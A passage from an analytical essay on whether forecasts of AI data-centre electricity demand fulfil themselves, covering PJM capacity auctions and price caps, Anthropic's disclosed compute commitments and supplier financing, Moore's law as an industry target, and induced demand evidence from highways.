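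The word "speculative" is also too strong. Utility Dive attributes the $6.2 billion to unbuilt data centres that could open by the delivery year, and some of these may already be under construction with signed contracts.

The split also depends on which group of data centres is added first. Suppose an auction would cost $10 billion without data centres, $10.3 billion with only the existing ones or only the forecast ones, and $16.4 billion with both. Whichever group is added second then appears to cause almost the whole increase. The monitor adds the forecast data centres second, which is reasonable for judging a forecast because the existing ones will be there whatever PJM predicts. But the resulting split does not show that an existing data centre puts less strain on the grid than a new one of the same size.

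### What a rerun leaves out

A rerun shows fairly directly how the forecast affected the price, because the monitor knows what owners offered and how PJM calculates the result. It is a less reliable estimate of what the auction would have cost without the data-centre boom, because it keeps the offers the same. If nobody had expected data centres, owners would have expected lower prices, and some would probably have closed old plants. With less capacity on offer, the auction would have cost more than in the rerun.

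Plant owners could similarly defend the high payments by arguing that an old plant that stays open supplies as much capacity as a new one and may need the money for repairs. There is also little sign that owners drove up the July price by withholding plants. Only about 193 MW of capacity that should have been in the auction was missing, compared with a shortfall of 6,831 MW, and PJM limited what owners could ask for their existing plants. The monitor nevertheless judged the three previous auctions uncompetitive.

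PJM agrees that data centres are the main reason for the shortage. Its *2027/2028 Shortfall Paper* (2026) attributes the shortage to a surge in their load combined with problems in global supply chains. But the monitor thinks forecasts of that load are too uncertain to use in an auction whose costs fall on everyone, and it rejects the idea that the prices simply reflect supply and demand. PJM told federal regulators that the uncertainty is no different from others it handles routinely, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026).

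### What the money bought

Even at $325, PJM secured only 149,182 MW, 6,831 MW below its requirement. That total includes 10,864 MW that some utilities supply for themselves outside the auction. Reserves will be 14.7% instead of the 20% PJM wants, though that does not mean there will be blackouts in 2028.

Very little of the capacity was new. New plants provided 317 MW, and upgrades to other plants provided 208 MW. At $325 per MW-day, these 525 MW will earn about $62 million in 2028/29. Customers who have agreed to cut their use when power is scarce will receive about $0.8 billion, and plants that already existed or had sold capacity before will receive the other $15.5 billion.

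PJM bought about 3,700 MW more in July than in December, mainly because it raised many plants' reliability ratings and owners held fewer plants out of the auction. The change in ratings also raised the requirement. Only about 1,300 MW of the 3,613 MW increase in the requirement came from a higher load forecast.

New capacity has lagged well behind the forecasts in each of the three latest auctions. The 2026/27 figures come from PJM. The figure for the increase in the 2027/28 forecast comes from the Southern Maryland Chronicle's *PJM capacity auction signals higher electricity costs in 2026* (2025), which attributes nearly all of the increase to data centres.

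| Delivery year | Increase in forecast peak (MW) | New plants and upgrades (MW) | New MW per forecast MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | 5,400 | 2,700 | 0.50 |
| 2027/28 | 5,250 | 774 | 0.15 |
| 2028/29 | 1,375 | 525 | 0.38 |

Over the three auctions, that comes to about a third of a megawatt for each megawatt added to the forecast. PJM needed a little over 0.9 to keep up. In Georgia the ratio was about 1.5, though that probably overstated the forecast's lasting effect.

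A third is a rough guide to the investment effect. It may be too high, since investors would have built some of these plants anyway. It may also be too low, because it leaves out old plants that stayed open because of the higher price. Prices also rose only in July 2024, so a company that ordered a gas turbine in response could still be waiting for it. After the July 2025 auction, PJM said that supply was "responding to the investment signal", according to Energy Central's *PJM’s latest capacity auction*. The next two auctions brought in less new capacity.

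### Why high prices have built so little

The price cap is the most disputed explanation. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, complained to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in December 2024 that PJM's maximum price was unreasonably high. Shapiro and PJM then agreed on a cap and a floor for two auctions. In January 2026, the White House and the region's governors asked PJM to keep the cap for two more auctions, according to Charles River Associates' *Grid Under Pressure*, and PJM's board agreed in February.

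PJM warns that a cap can reduce investment. In the short run, though, the cap in the July auction saved customers a lot of money with almost no loss of capacity. When PJM simulated the auction without the cap or floor, the price rose to $554.72 in most of the region and $776.69 around Chicago. The total cost rose by $13.3 billion, but PJM obtained only 77 MW more, because owners had already sold nearly everything they offered.

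The simulation can't show whether the cap discourages construction, because it used the offers that owners made with the cap in place. An investor who expected $555 for many years might have started building a plant that nobody offered in July. The cap also weakens the link between forecasts and construction, because once the price reaches the cap, a higher forecast can't raise it further.

Another weakness is that each auction sets the price for only one year. A plant that PJM counts as 1,000 MW earns about $119 million a year at $325 per megawatt per day, but would have earned only $11 million at the 2024/25 price. A bank asked to lend for 20 years has to consider both prices. The plant also earns money from selling electricity, but the capacity price could collapse if its competitors all build at once.

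PJM normally holds its auctions more than three years before the delivery year begins. After several delays, it held the July 2025 auction less than a year before the delivery year, and the July 2026 auction about 23 months before. Only projects that are already well advanced can open in 23 months.

New plants also have to wait for a grid connection. FactSet argues that PJM's basic problem is the long delay in bringing plants into service, and that buying more capacity would probably not solve it. PJM has been clearing its backlog of applications and has created a faster route for up to 10 large projects with state support. Few of these projects can add capacity before the end of the decade if they still need turbines.

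Frequent rule changes may also deter investors. In October 2024, PJM's then chief executive, Manu Asthana, warned that any change to auction rules or dates can damage confidence (Energy Central, *Panels Debate PJM Capacity Market Design at OPSI Annual Meeting*, 2024). Julia Hoos of the research firm Aurora Energy called the risk "an intervention doom loop" (Howland, *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, 2026). In such a loop, high prices lead politicians to intervene, which makes investors hesitate, and the resulting shortage keeps prices high.

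Doubts about the forecasts have a similar effect. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) concluded that investors were reluctant to build partly because nobody knew how fast data-centre load would grow. PJM's price formula makes no allowance for doubts about a forecast, but investors can, so a forecast can raise customers' bills without leading anyone to build.

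### Two forecast cuts in 2026

PJM lowered its near-term forecast in January 2026, partly because it had begun vetting large loads more strictly. S&P Global (2026) puts the reduction at about 3%, with an increase of 8% by 2040. Georgia Power's forecasts had shifted in the same way.

A 3% cut in the 2027/28 forecast would lower PJM's capacity requirement by about 4,600 MW, or 70% of the 6,517 MW shortfall in that year's auction, held a month earlier. But PJM had already set the price using its January 2025 forecast, and customers will pay that price until May 2028.

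The forecast cut did not lower prices in the next auction, in July. The price was again at the cap, and without the cap it would have been much higher. S&P Global had modelled that the lower forecast and a new demand curve would together reduce the price by $38 per megawatt per day in the near term. New capacity fell from 774 to 525 MW, but the forecast cut probably did not cause this, because almost any plant that could open by 2028 was under way before January.

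The "backstop" purchase is a clearer test. PJM's board proposed it in January 2026 to buy capacity that the ordinary auctions had failed to attract, with contracts of up to 15 years. PJM set the target at about 6,800 MW, the shortfall from the July auction, and planned to take offers from September 30. On September 29, FERC accepted most of the plan but suspended it for five months because of concerns about who would pay. FERC's chair called the situation a "mess" (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'*).

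Under the amended proposal that PJM filed on October 29, it will take offers in March 2027 and use new figures from utilities to set the final target in April. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (2026) gives an average price limit of $555 per megawatt per day, almost exactly the price that PJM's simulation of the July auction produced without a cap.

Then utilities lowered their forecasts of large loads. Analysts at the investment bank Jefferies calculated that the purchase could shrink to as little as 630 MW (Howland, 2026, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*). At the price limit, 6,800 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year, or $21 billion over 15 years. At the same price, 630 MW would cost $130 million a year, or $1.9 billion over 15 years.

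Here the forecast strongly affects planned investment. Because the target equals the shortfall, each megawatt that PJM cuts from the forecast reduces the planned purchase by about 0.94 MW. Cutting the forecast by about 6,600 MW, only 4% of forecast peak load, would reduce the target from 6,800 to 630 MW. However, PJM has not bought anything yet and can still revise the target in either direction.

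The lower forecasts may also partly reflect how PJM intends to divide the cost. Under the October plan, an area pays a smaller share if its utilities report less firm growth in large loads. Utilities had much less reason to be cautious when the whole region shared the cost of the ordinary auctions. They may only have removed weak projects, but their incentive to report less growth makes their figures less convincing.

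If PJM buys 6,800 MW, it will use a forecast for a single year to commit customers to 15 years of payments. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, objects that the contracts would pay plants until 2043 whether or not the data centres came, and that no data-centre company has committed to paying for them. Private contracts between data centres and power plants would avoid this problem, and PJM will subtract the capacity they cover from its target. In June, PJM began helping the two sides find each other.

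### The monitor's alternative

The monitor wants to take data centres out of the main auction. Under Monitoring Analytics' *Proposed backstop auction design* (2026), PJM would first buy capacity for everyone else, then hold a separate auction in which individual data centres bid for 15 years of capacity from new plants. Each data centre would sign a contract with a plant, and other customers would not have to pay if either defaulted.

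No capacity would then be bought for forecast demand without a customer behind it, which would remove the risk that households pay for data centres that never open. But the plan could make a low forecast self-fulfilling. If few new data centres were willing to sign for 15 years, investors would build little capacity, and PJM would have little room to connect the rest. The monitor would prefer that those data centres wait until there is enough capacity, rather than have PJM connect customers the grid can't serve reliably.

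The Data Center Coalition, whose members include Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, opposed proposals to make data centres supply their own power or accept cuts when demand peaks. Canary Media reports that the coalition joined governors and utilities in backing an alternative that would only encourage data centres to do so.

### The dispute over the December 2026 auction

PJM is due to take bids from December 9 to 15 for capacity in 2029/30, with a price cap of $337.83 and a floor of $181.91. According to Liu, PJM had planned to leave new data-centre load out of this auction but dropped the idea after FERC rejected a related proposal in October.

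On November 18, consumer advocates from several states asked PJM to delay the auction, and the market monitor also wanted a delay (Howland, 2026, *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). The monitor expects data-centre load to add $5 billion to $10 billion to the auction's cost. PJM's board refused on November 25, and two days later the advocates for Ohio, Maryland, Pennsylvania, Delaware and Illinois took their request to FERC. They want PJM to remove large data centres from the forecast and buy capacity for them separately. They also argue that FERC could find it hard to order refunds or a new auction once PJM has the results.

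The board replied that it had set the date in November 2024 and that a late change would disrupt the market. It also said that removing data centres could leave the grid with too little capacity, and that the price cap protects customers. The advocates answer that the cap does not limit how much capacity PJM buys. That is true, but only about 1,300 MW of offers went unsold in July, and buying all of it at the cap would have added about $150 million. A stronger point for the advocates is that the cap is itself a high price. The monitor estimates that the July auction would have cost $6.3 billion less without data centres, even with the cap in place.

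The autumn revisions also weaken PJM's claim that this uncertainty is routine. A 4% forecast error would matter little if PJM had plenty of spare capacity, but it is now nearly as large as the whole shortfall. Removing every large data centre from the forecast would also be a mistake, because many are already running and others will open before 2029.

FERC had not ruled on the delay by December 4. It has given the parties until December 17, two days after bidding closes, to respond to the complaint. Unless FERC acts sooner, PJM will publish the results on December 22, a few weeks before its next load forecast. The previous winter, PJM also held an auction in December and lowered its near-term forecast in January.

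## How forecasts of AI compute become chip orders and contracts

Most of the large loads in PJM's forecast come from AI companies and their suppliers expecting to need more computing power (compute). AI companies sign contracts for compute years in advance, and their suppliers order chips and build factories to fulfil them. A utility may treat these contracts as evidence of demand, although they are themselves based on forecasts. The chip industry has planned around shared forecasts for decades, and it turned the most famous one, Moore's law, into a target.

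### Moore's law as a target

In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the doubling period to two years.

Chipmakers planned around Moore's Law. The historian Cyrus Mody explains why in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* Making a chip takes many steps, and the companies that supply the machines and materials for each step don't know all of one another's plans. A machine that prints smaller circuits is useless without a light-sensitive coating fine enough to record them. Roadmaps gave every supplier the same goals.

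The US chip industry's roadmaps used Moore's law as a baseline, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a survey for the research organisation RAND. The survey quotes Moore's remark that the law had become "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", because every company knew it would fall behind if it left the curve the law predicted. Unlike the depositors in Merton's bank, many of these companies knew they were following a target. Mody adds that even their chief executives felt bound by the target, since they believed their competitors and suppliers were bound too.

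Others doubt that the target mattered much. The writer Kevin Kelly argues that the trend lies in the materials of microelectronics, so people could do little to speed it up or slow it down. Another explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright found that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time total output doubled. If Q is the number of units made so far, the cost of a unit follows

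cost = c × Q^(−b),

where c is the cost of the first unit and b is about 0.32 for a 20% fall. If total output doubles every year, cost falls by 20% every year, and the result looks like Moore's law although nobody set a date for anything. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues compared the two kinds of curve for 62 technologies and found that they predicted costs almost equally well, because output usually grew exponentially too.

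Mody notes that people have kept reformulating Moore's law to preserve its accuracy. This suggests that the target alone did not set the pace, since the industry would then have had no need to change it. The roadmaps probably helped suppliers to be ready at the same time, which would have made progress faster and steadier within the limits of engineering and cost. We don't know how much faster, because we can't observe how the industry would have developed without them.

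### What Anthropic has promised to buy

AI companies have no common roadmap of this kind. Each forecasts its own needs and signs contracts to meet them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to disclose its contracts in autumn 2026 because it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

On November 2, Anthropic reported about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, almost all for compute and infrastructure (Rijo, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, 2026). Eight days later, an amended filing put the total at $900.9 billion, with payments running to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026).

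Anthropic can leave some of these commitments much more easily than others. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives the amounts for the three cloud companies below. The end dates and exit terms for those companies, and the figures for Broadcom, come from an earlier draft of the filing that Reuters saw in September, described in KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The SpaceX terms are in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

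| Supplier | Commitment | Length | How Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | To July 2033 | It must pay for any shortfall in use |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | To April 2036 | Similar terms to Google's |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only if Microsoft seriously breaches the contract and fails to put it right |
| Broadcom (chip leases) | About $161.2 billion | Not disclosed in the press reports | Only if one side defaults |
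| SpaceX (May 2026 deal) | $1.25 billion a month | To May 2029 | Either side can give 90 days' notice |

The SpaceX deal is worth nearly $45 billion if it runs to full term, but at any time Anthropic is committed to only about the next three months, which cost about $3.75 billion. Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) reports that further deals between May and October raised the possible total with SpaceX to $120.5 billion. With such deals, the headline total can be much larger than what a company has to buy. Across all of Anthropic's contracts, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion depends on conditions or comes with a right to terminate, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026). The remaining $682 billion or so, about 76%, is harder to get out of. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion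 of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

### How take-or-pay contracts work

The Google and Amazon contracts are take-or-pay, so Anthropic owes the minimum whether or not it uses the capacity. Suppose an AI company forecasts that it will need $10 billion of compute a year and signs a five-year take-or-pay contract for that amount. A year later it finds that it needs only $6 billion. It could have revised its forecast for free before signing, but now it owes $10 billion a year regardless, and using the other $4 billion of capacity costs it almost nothing extra. It may cut its prices to attract customers, or train a larger model than it had planned. Either choice brings its compute and electricity use closer to the original forecast.

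A contract secures payment only if the buyer can pay. Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in contract payments, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. If the second figure includes the first, payments will average about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate. It also had about $131 billion on hand in October, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That would cover the first year's payments but would not last long after that.

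Anthropic's customers have committed to pay it far less than it has committed to pay for compute. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and that many customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has been offering discounts to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend, which passes some of its obligation on to them.

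Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in December 2025 that the company has to arrange compute years before it knows how much revenue that compute will bring in. If it buys too little, customers go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. According to EconoTimes, Amodei said the company plans around growth near the 10th percentile of its expectations, meaning it sees a roughly 90% chance of growing faster.

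If Anthropic still plans this way, its contracts reflect a cautious version of its forecast. Outsiders cannot check how cautious, because they do not know Anthropic's 10th-percentile forecast. Anthropic had grown twelvefold in a year by the third quarter of 2026, and a company growing that fast could have a low scenario that looks very high to anyone else.

### From cloud contracts to factories and turbines

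Cloud companies have to build data centres before they can deliver what they have sold. Barclays estimated that Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle would together invest roughly $390 billion in 2025, 71% more than the year before, Axios reports. These companies can usually cut the next year's budget more easily than Anthropic can leave a ten-year contract, although their contracts with customers limit how far they can cut.

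Anthropic is also arranging its own data centres, for which partners find the land and power. Forlini puts the rent at $125.2 billion over five-year leases, but Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a 20-year lease of roughly 401 MW at a Kentucky campus, which the developer TeraWulf is to deliver in 2027 and 2028. A utility has much more reason to build for a 20-year lease than for a customer who can leave after 90 days.

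Chip factories come next in the chain. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, told investors in January 2026 that it would invest $52 billion to $56 billion that year. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, said he was nervous about spending so much, so he had questioned both TSMC's customers and the cloud companies that buy from them. This was a sensible check because the cloud companies could show him whether AI was bringing in money. But their plans for later years depend partly on contracts with AI companies, so Wei was hearing some of the same forecasts again from a different company. If orders weaken, TSMC can delay buying equipment, but it cannot undo its spending on finished factories.

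Omdia found for PJM's consultants that makers of AI memory have none left to allocate. When supplies are this tight, a buyer gains by ordering early and ordering more than it needs, as developers do with grid connections. In the chip shortage of 2021, many manufacturers placed surplus orders and cut them once supply recovered. Orders for AI memory may be inflated in the same way, and a memory maker that adds factories to meet them could end up with too many.

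The chain ends with gas turbines, of which buyers ordered 51 GW in 2025. Some buyers pay for a place in the production queue before placing a firm order, as Georgia Power did before regulators had approved its plants. Data-centre developers are now buying turbines too, because the grid cannot connect their sites fast enough. BloombergNEF estimates that the US grid has never connected more than 10 GW of new data-centre demand in a year. If that rate does not rise, developers will have to build 48 GW of gas generation at their own sites by 2035 to meet BloombergNEF's base-case forecast. They have announced 124 GW, but BloombergNEF could find a target opening date for only 56% of it.

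Investments towards the end of the chain tend to last longer. Anthropic leases equipment for five years and buys cloud services for seven to ten, while Georgia Power expects its gas plants to run for 45 years. The AI company can therefore change its plans several times before the utility has recovered its costs.

### When suppliers finance their customers

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell compute to Anthropic, own shares in it, buy its models and compete with it. Broadcom may lend Anthropic up to $42 billion, Google $20 billion and Amazon $15 billion for infrastructure, according to Forlini. The chip designer AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares and to supply Anthropic with compute expected to be worth more than $20 billion. AMD's money could therefore pay for up to a quarter of the first $20 billion of that compute.

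Broadcom's loans are the clearest example. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the loans pay the rent on Anthropic's chips and that the 9% interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash. Broadcom can therefore count on income from the leases before Anthropic has had to earn the money. A separate company that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic has about $35 billion of debt, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Cape Fear Advisors had to piece this arrangement together from the filings of four other companies.

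Investment in an AI company, a cloud company's growing order backlog, a chip designer's rising sales and loans for the equipment may all rest on one forecast of how much compute the AI company will need. If so, they are not independent signs of demand. Suppose each sign alone gives an estimate of future load with a typical error of 20 GW. Averaging the four estimates reduces the typical error to 10 GW if their errors are independent, but leaves it at 20 GW if all four repeat the same forecast.

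Sarma and colleagues rate capital investment as one of the most robust signals of AI progress, and by robust they mean consistent and independent, not necessarily accurate. But they also say that optimistic forecasts attract funding. If so, investment is not independent of the forecasts it seems to confirm.

Supplier finance is still some evidence of demand, because the suppliers can lose their money. Broadcom has good reason to study Anthropic's business before lending it $42 billion. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, so that money could stop if Anthropic had too few customers. Finance with such conditions is much less circular than a loan that only pays the lender's own invoices.

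### Power forecasts based on chip sales

BloombergNEF's upper-bound scenario is based on Bloomberg Intelligence's forecast of AI chip sales. In the scenario, the world adds 325 GW of data-centre capacity by 2033, with 207 GW (64%) of it in the US.

A forecast of chip sales depends heavily on what buyers have ordered and what they say they will order. If a forecaster then uses it to predict electricity demand, an error can travel through the whole chain:

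1. An AI company expects to need 10 GW of compute, which is 4 GW too much, and orders chips for all of it.
2. Chipmakers expand, and analysts raise their sales forecasts.
3. A power forecaster converts the extra sales into 10 GW of load.
4. Utilities see that the chip-based forecast agrees with developers' requests for connections, and build for 10 GW.

The agreement in the last step proves little, because the chip orders and the connection requests both came from the AI company's plan. London Economics compared load forecasts with chip supply, which can reveal projects that developers have filed with several utilities. But if chip buyers and data-centre developers make the same mistake, this comparison cannot reveal it.

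BloombergNEF avoids this problem by leaving the chip scenario out of its base case, which rests on announced projects and the limits on energy supply. By 2033 the scenario is 63 GW above the base case. BloombergNEF says this gap could close if developers build data centres and power plants at unprecedented speed, if companies install more of the chips abroad or replace old chips sooner, or if buyers purchase fewer chips. Someone who cites the 63 GW as a shortage that utilities must fill assumes that construction will close the whole gap.

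That buyers might purchase fewer chips also shows that the influence runs in both directions. AI companies may order chips for 150 GW of new data centres if they expect the US to have power for that much, or for 120 GW if they expect power for only 120 GW. A chip-based forecast would seem to confirm either expectation.

Buying chips helps create demand for electricity. Chips lose value quickly as better ones come out, so a company without power for its chips will pay a high price for electricity or install its own turbines. A chip order based on a guess about demand can therefore lead to real demand. This makes deliveries better evidence of electricity demand than orders, though only chips that are running use much electricity.

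### Signs of independent demand

So far, customers have been willing to pay for the compute. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17.0 billion a year later. Forlini reports that in the second quarter of 2026 it earned a little over two dollars for each dollar it spent on compute. Some of that revenue comes from its own suppliers, but the filing lists more than 11,900 customers that each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year. Growth has slowed, though, to 47% in the third quarter.

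Anthropic has also been short of compute. According to Rijo, it spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on short-term contracts that cost significantly more than its long-term ones, and it named them as one of two main reasons for its operating loss. A company with too much capacity would have had no reason to buy these contracts, so Anthropic had apparently ordered too little, as one would expect from a company planning around a low-growth scenario.

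The shortage is weaker evidence of demand across the industry. Short-term compute may be expensive partly because other AI companies have reserved capacity for years ahead, based on their own forecasts. Anthropic also needs compute to develop models, so the $5.0 billion may not all have gone toward serving customers.

Some outside forecasts have also proved too low. BloombergNEF, for example, underestimated how much data-centre capacity the US would have at the end of 2025. AI experts have moved their predictions earlier too. Sarma and colleagues report that between large surveys in 2022 and 2023, the median estimate of when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. A few well-known forecasters have since moved their predictions later. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, changed an estimate for a similar milestone from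 about 2027 to about 2030.

Such revisions cannot show whether a forecast fulfilled itself. AI company leaders order compute based on their own expectations. If their predictions come true, they may have understood the technology better, spent money to make them come true, or both. Good forecasts of AI capabilities could still lead to bad forecasts of electricity use.

### Did earlier spending create the demand?

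Customers pay for AI models because the models can do useful work, and the models can do that work partly because companies spent heavily on compute. The reason they spent so much was itself a forecast. Researchers had found that a model's average error in predicting text, called its loss, falls in a regular way as developers use more compute for training. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, write the avoidable part of the loss as

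L = A × C^(−α),

where C is the amount of compute, adjusted for improvements in algorithms and hardware, and A and α are constants. By their calculation, halving the rate of errors on a task takes roughly 90 times as much training compute, which corresponds to an α of about 0.15. They say that companies invested exponentially growing sums because of regularities like this one, and that the spending let a handful of them offer better models than anyone else.

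The expectation that AI would improve was partly self-fulfilling. Companies would hardly have paid for 90 times as much compute if they hadn't believed the formula, and the better models would have come later or not at all. But the expectation came true only because the formula was roughly right, and its accuracy didn't depend on anyone believing it. If it had been wrong, the same spending would have produced disappointing models and probably much less revenue.

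Compute is only one cause of AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that larger training runs still improve models, but that a growing share of the improvement comes from techniques developers apply after the initial training. Some of these let a model use more compute each time it answers a question, so electricity use depends more on how much customers use the model. Fogelson and colleagues add that smaller, cheaper models have often matched the most expensive ones in less than a year. This suggests that lower spending might have delayed many of today's abilities by a fairly short time. The delay could have been longer if developers of the cheaper models learned from the expensive ones.

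Most of Anthropic's latest commitments, which total $900.9 billion, are for compute it has not yet received, so that compute can't have produced the revenue of 2026. That revenue came more from earlier, smaller investments, such as the cloud companies' spending in 2025. It is reasonable evidence that there were customers for the compute those investments paid for, but the new commitments are many times larger than anything Anthropic has paid for so far.

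Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, may add to the spending. Sarma and colleagues write that optimistic forecasts attract money and talented staff, which may speed up development, while pessimistic ones may slow it down. They do not estimate how large these effects are. They also warn that forecasters and AI companies may make the same mistakes because they share social circles and incentives. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (Herrera, 2026) describes a similar loop, in which finance pays for infrastructure, infrastructure makes better AI possible, and the hope of higher productivity attracts more finance. The loop can also break, because better AI may not raise productivity and investors may lose patience before it does. Herrera presents this as a conceptual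 framework and does not test it or estimate the size of the effect.

If the loop has worked as these authors describe, some of the demand that utilities treat as independent of forecasts exists because AI companies acted on earlier forecasts. But AI companies and their investors made those forecasts, which were about what compute could do. A utility that had forecast less load in 2023 would not have changed what anyone believed about larger models, though it could have affected how many data centres got power in its territory.

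## Whether new capacity creates new demand

Suppose a utility builds a 1,000 MW line because of a high forecast, and by 2030 data centres are using all of it. The line may have created this demand, served customers who were already waiting, or drawn customers away from another utility.

### Four reasons why a new line fills up

An invented breakdown of the 1,000 MW shows how much the difference matters:

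| Demand | What would have happened without the line | Use of the line (MW) | Added to national load in 2030 (MW) | Added to national load in 2033 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The customers stay without power | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| Moved from another region | The customers open in another state | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Brought forward in time | The customers open in 2032 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Induced | Nobody wants the power | 100 | 100 | 100 |
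| Total | | 1,000 | 700 | 500 |

The utility's load is 1,000 MW higher in both years, but the country's load is only 700 MW higher in 2030 and 500 MW higher in 2033. Only the 100 MW in the "induced" row is strictly induced demand, because those customers did not want power until the line made it cheaper or quicker to get. The capacity effect (b in the model of self-fulfilling forecasts) is therefore 0.1 for the country. The utility would measure at least 0.4, because it also gained the customers who moved.

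Customers who were waiting for power are easy to confuse with customers whose demand the new line induced, because neither group would have used power without the line. But the waiting customers already had projects and would have connected on the old terms if the utility had had the capacity, so a forecast that included them was right about demand that existed before the line was built.

The table lists demand brought forward as temporary, but it can become permanent. If a data centre due in 2032 opened in 2029 instead, and investors lost interest in AI in 2031, it would probably keep running because its owner had already paid for it. On the original schedule, it might never have opened.

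### What new roads do to traffic

The best evidence that infrastructure creates its own use comes from roads. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, studied interstate highways in 228 US metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003. Over those 20 years the average area added about 12% to its highway lanes, while traffic on them doubled. Much of that growth had other causes, so the two economists compared areas with more and fewer lanes. They estimated

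ln Q = A + ρ ln R + other factors,

where Q is the distance vehicles drive on an area's interstates, R is the total length of the lanes and A is a constant. The elasticity, ρ, shows how strongly driving responds to road capacity. If ρ is 1, then 10% more lanes lead to 10% more driving, and the highways are as crowded as before.

Traffic can also lead to road building. Governments may build where traffic is growing, or in declining areas to support them. Duranton and Turner therefore needed differences in road supply that did not depend on modern traffic. They found them in three old maps: a 1947 plan for the interstate system, the main railways of 1898, and the routes of expeditions between 1835 and 1850. Areas on these routes tend to have more highway today. But once the calculation allows for population and geography, the path of an expedition in 1840 should affect modern traffic only through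 the roads that followed it. Duranton and Turner used the maps to predict how much highway each area would have, then measured how traffic varied with the predicted amount.

This method gave an elasticity of 1.03, with a likely range of about 0.8 to 1.25. A simple comparison between areas gave 0.86, and a comparison of changes over time gave 1.00. These methods have different weaknesses, so their rough agreement is good evidence that new highways fill with traffic.

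Duranton and Turner also estimated where the extra driving came from:

- Trucks accounted for 19% to 29% of it.
- Households driving more accounted for 9% to 39%.
- People moving to the area accounted for 5% to 21%.
- Traffic diverted from other roads in the area accounted for at most 10%.

The low ends of these ranges add up to only a third of the increase, so the accounting may be incomplete. Some of the trucks and new residents would otherwise have used roads in other cities, so driving probably increased less nationally than locally. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Can We Build Our Way Out of Urban Traffic Congestion* (2020) calls the whole local increase "induced travel" and treats induced demand as a narrower category.

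The result depends on the old maps having no other connection with modern traffic, which nobody can test fully. Used alone, the 1947 plan gives an elasticity of 1.10, the railways 1.03 and the expeditions 0.75. The elasticity may have fallen between 1983 and 2003, perhaps because governments built the most useful highways first, but the decline is not statistically significant. *Congestion in Highways When Tolls and Railroads Matter* (Garcia-López, Pasidis and Viladecans-Marsal, 2022) studied 545 European cities and also found that new highway lanes led to more traffic, though the increase was considerably smaller in cities that charged drivers to use the roads.

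British governments once planned roads by forecasting traffic and building enough to carry it, a practice that became known as "predict and provide". In 1989 the government forecast that traffic would grow by 83% to 142% by 2025, and announced a much larger road programme. When officials judged whether a new road was worth its cost, they usually assumed that people would make the same number of trips with or without it. In 1994 a government advisory committee concluded that new roads could generate traffic, so officials using this assumption could overestimate how much congestion a road would relieve. Protests and tight budgets also weakened the programme, and in 1998 a new government officially abandoned the practice. Under predict and provide, a traffic forecast could come true partly because the government had built roads to meet it.

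### How far the comparison with roads holds

A crowded grid resembles a crowded road because customers want to use more than its capacity allows. But a road elasticity near 1 does not mean that b is near 1. Suppose customers want 160 GW however much capacity utilities build, so b is zero. If utilities raise capacity from 100 to 110 GW, load also rises by 10%, an elasticity of 1, but the extra load only meets demand that already existed.

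Roads and grids also ration capacity differently. Anyone can drive onto a busy highway, and traffic slows until some people stay home. A new lane makes their trips worthwhile again. Utilities instead make developers wait, even those willing to pay the current price. New grid capacity is therefore likely to go first to customers who were already waiting, so a new power line that fills up is weaker evidence of induced demand than a new road that does.

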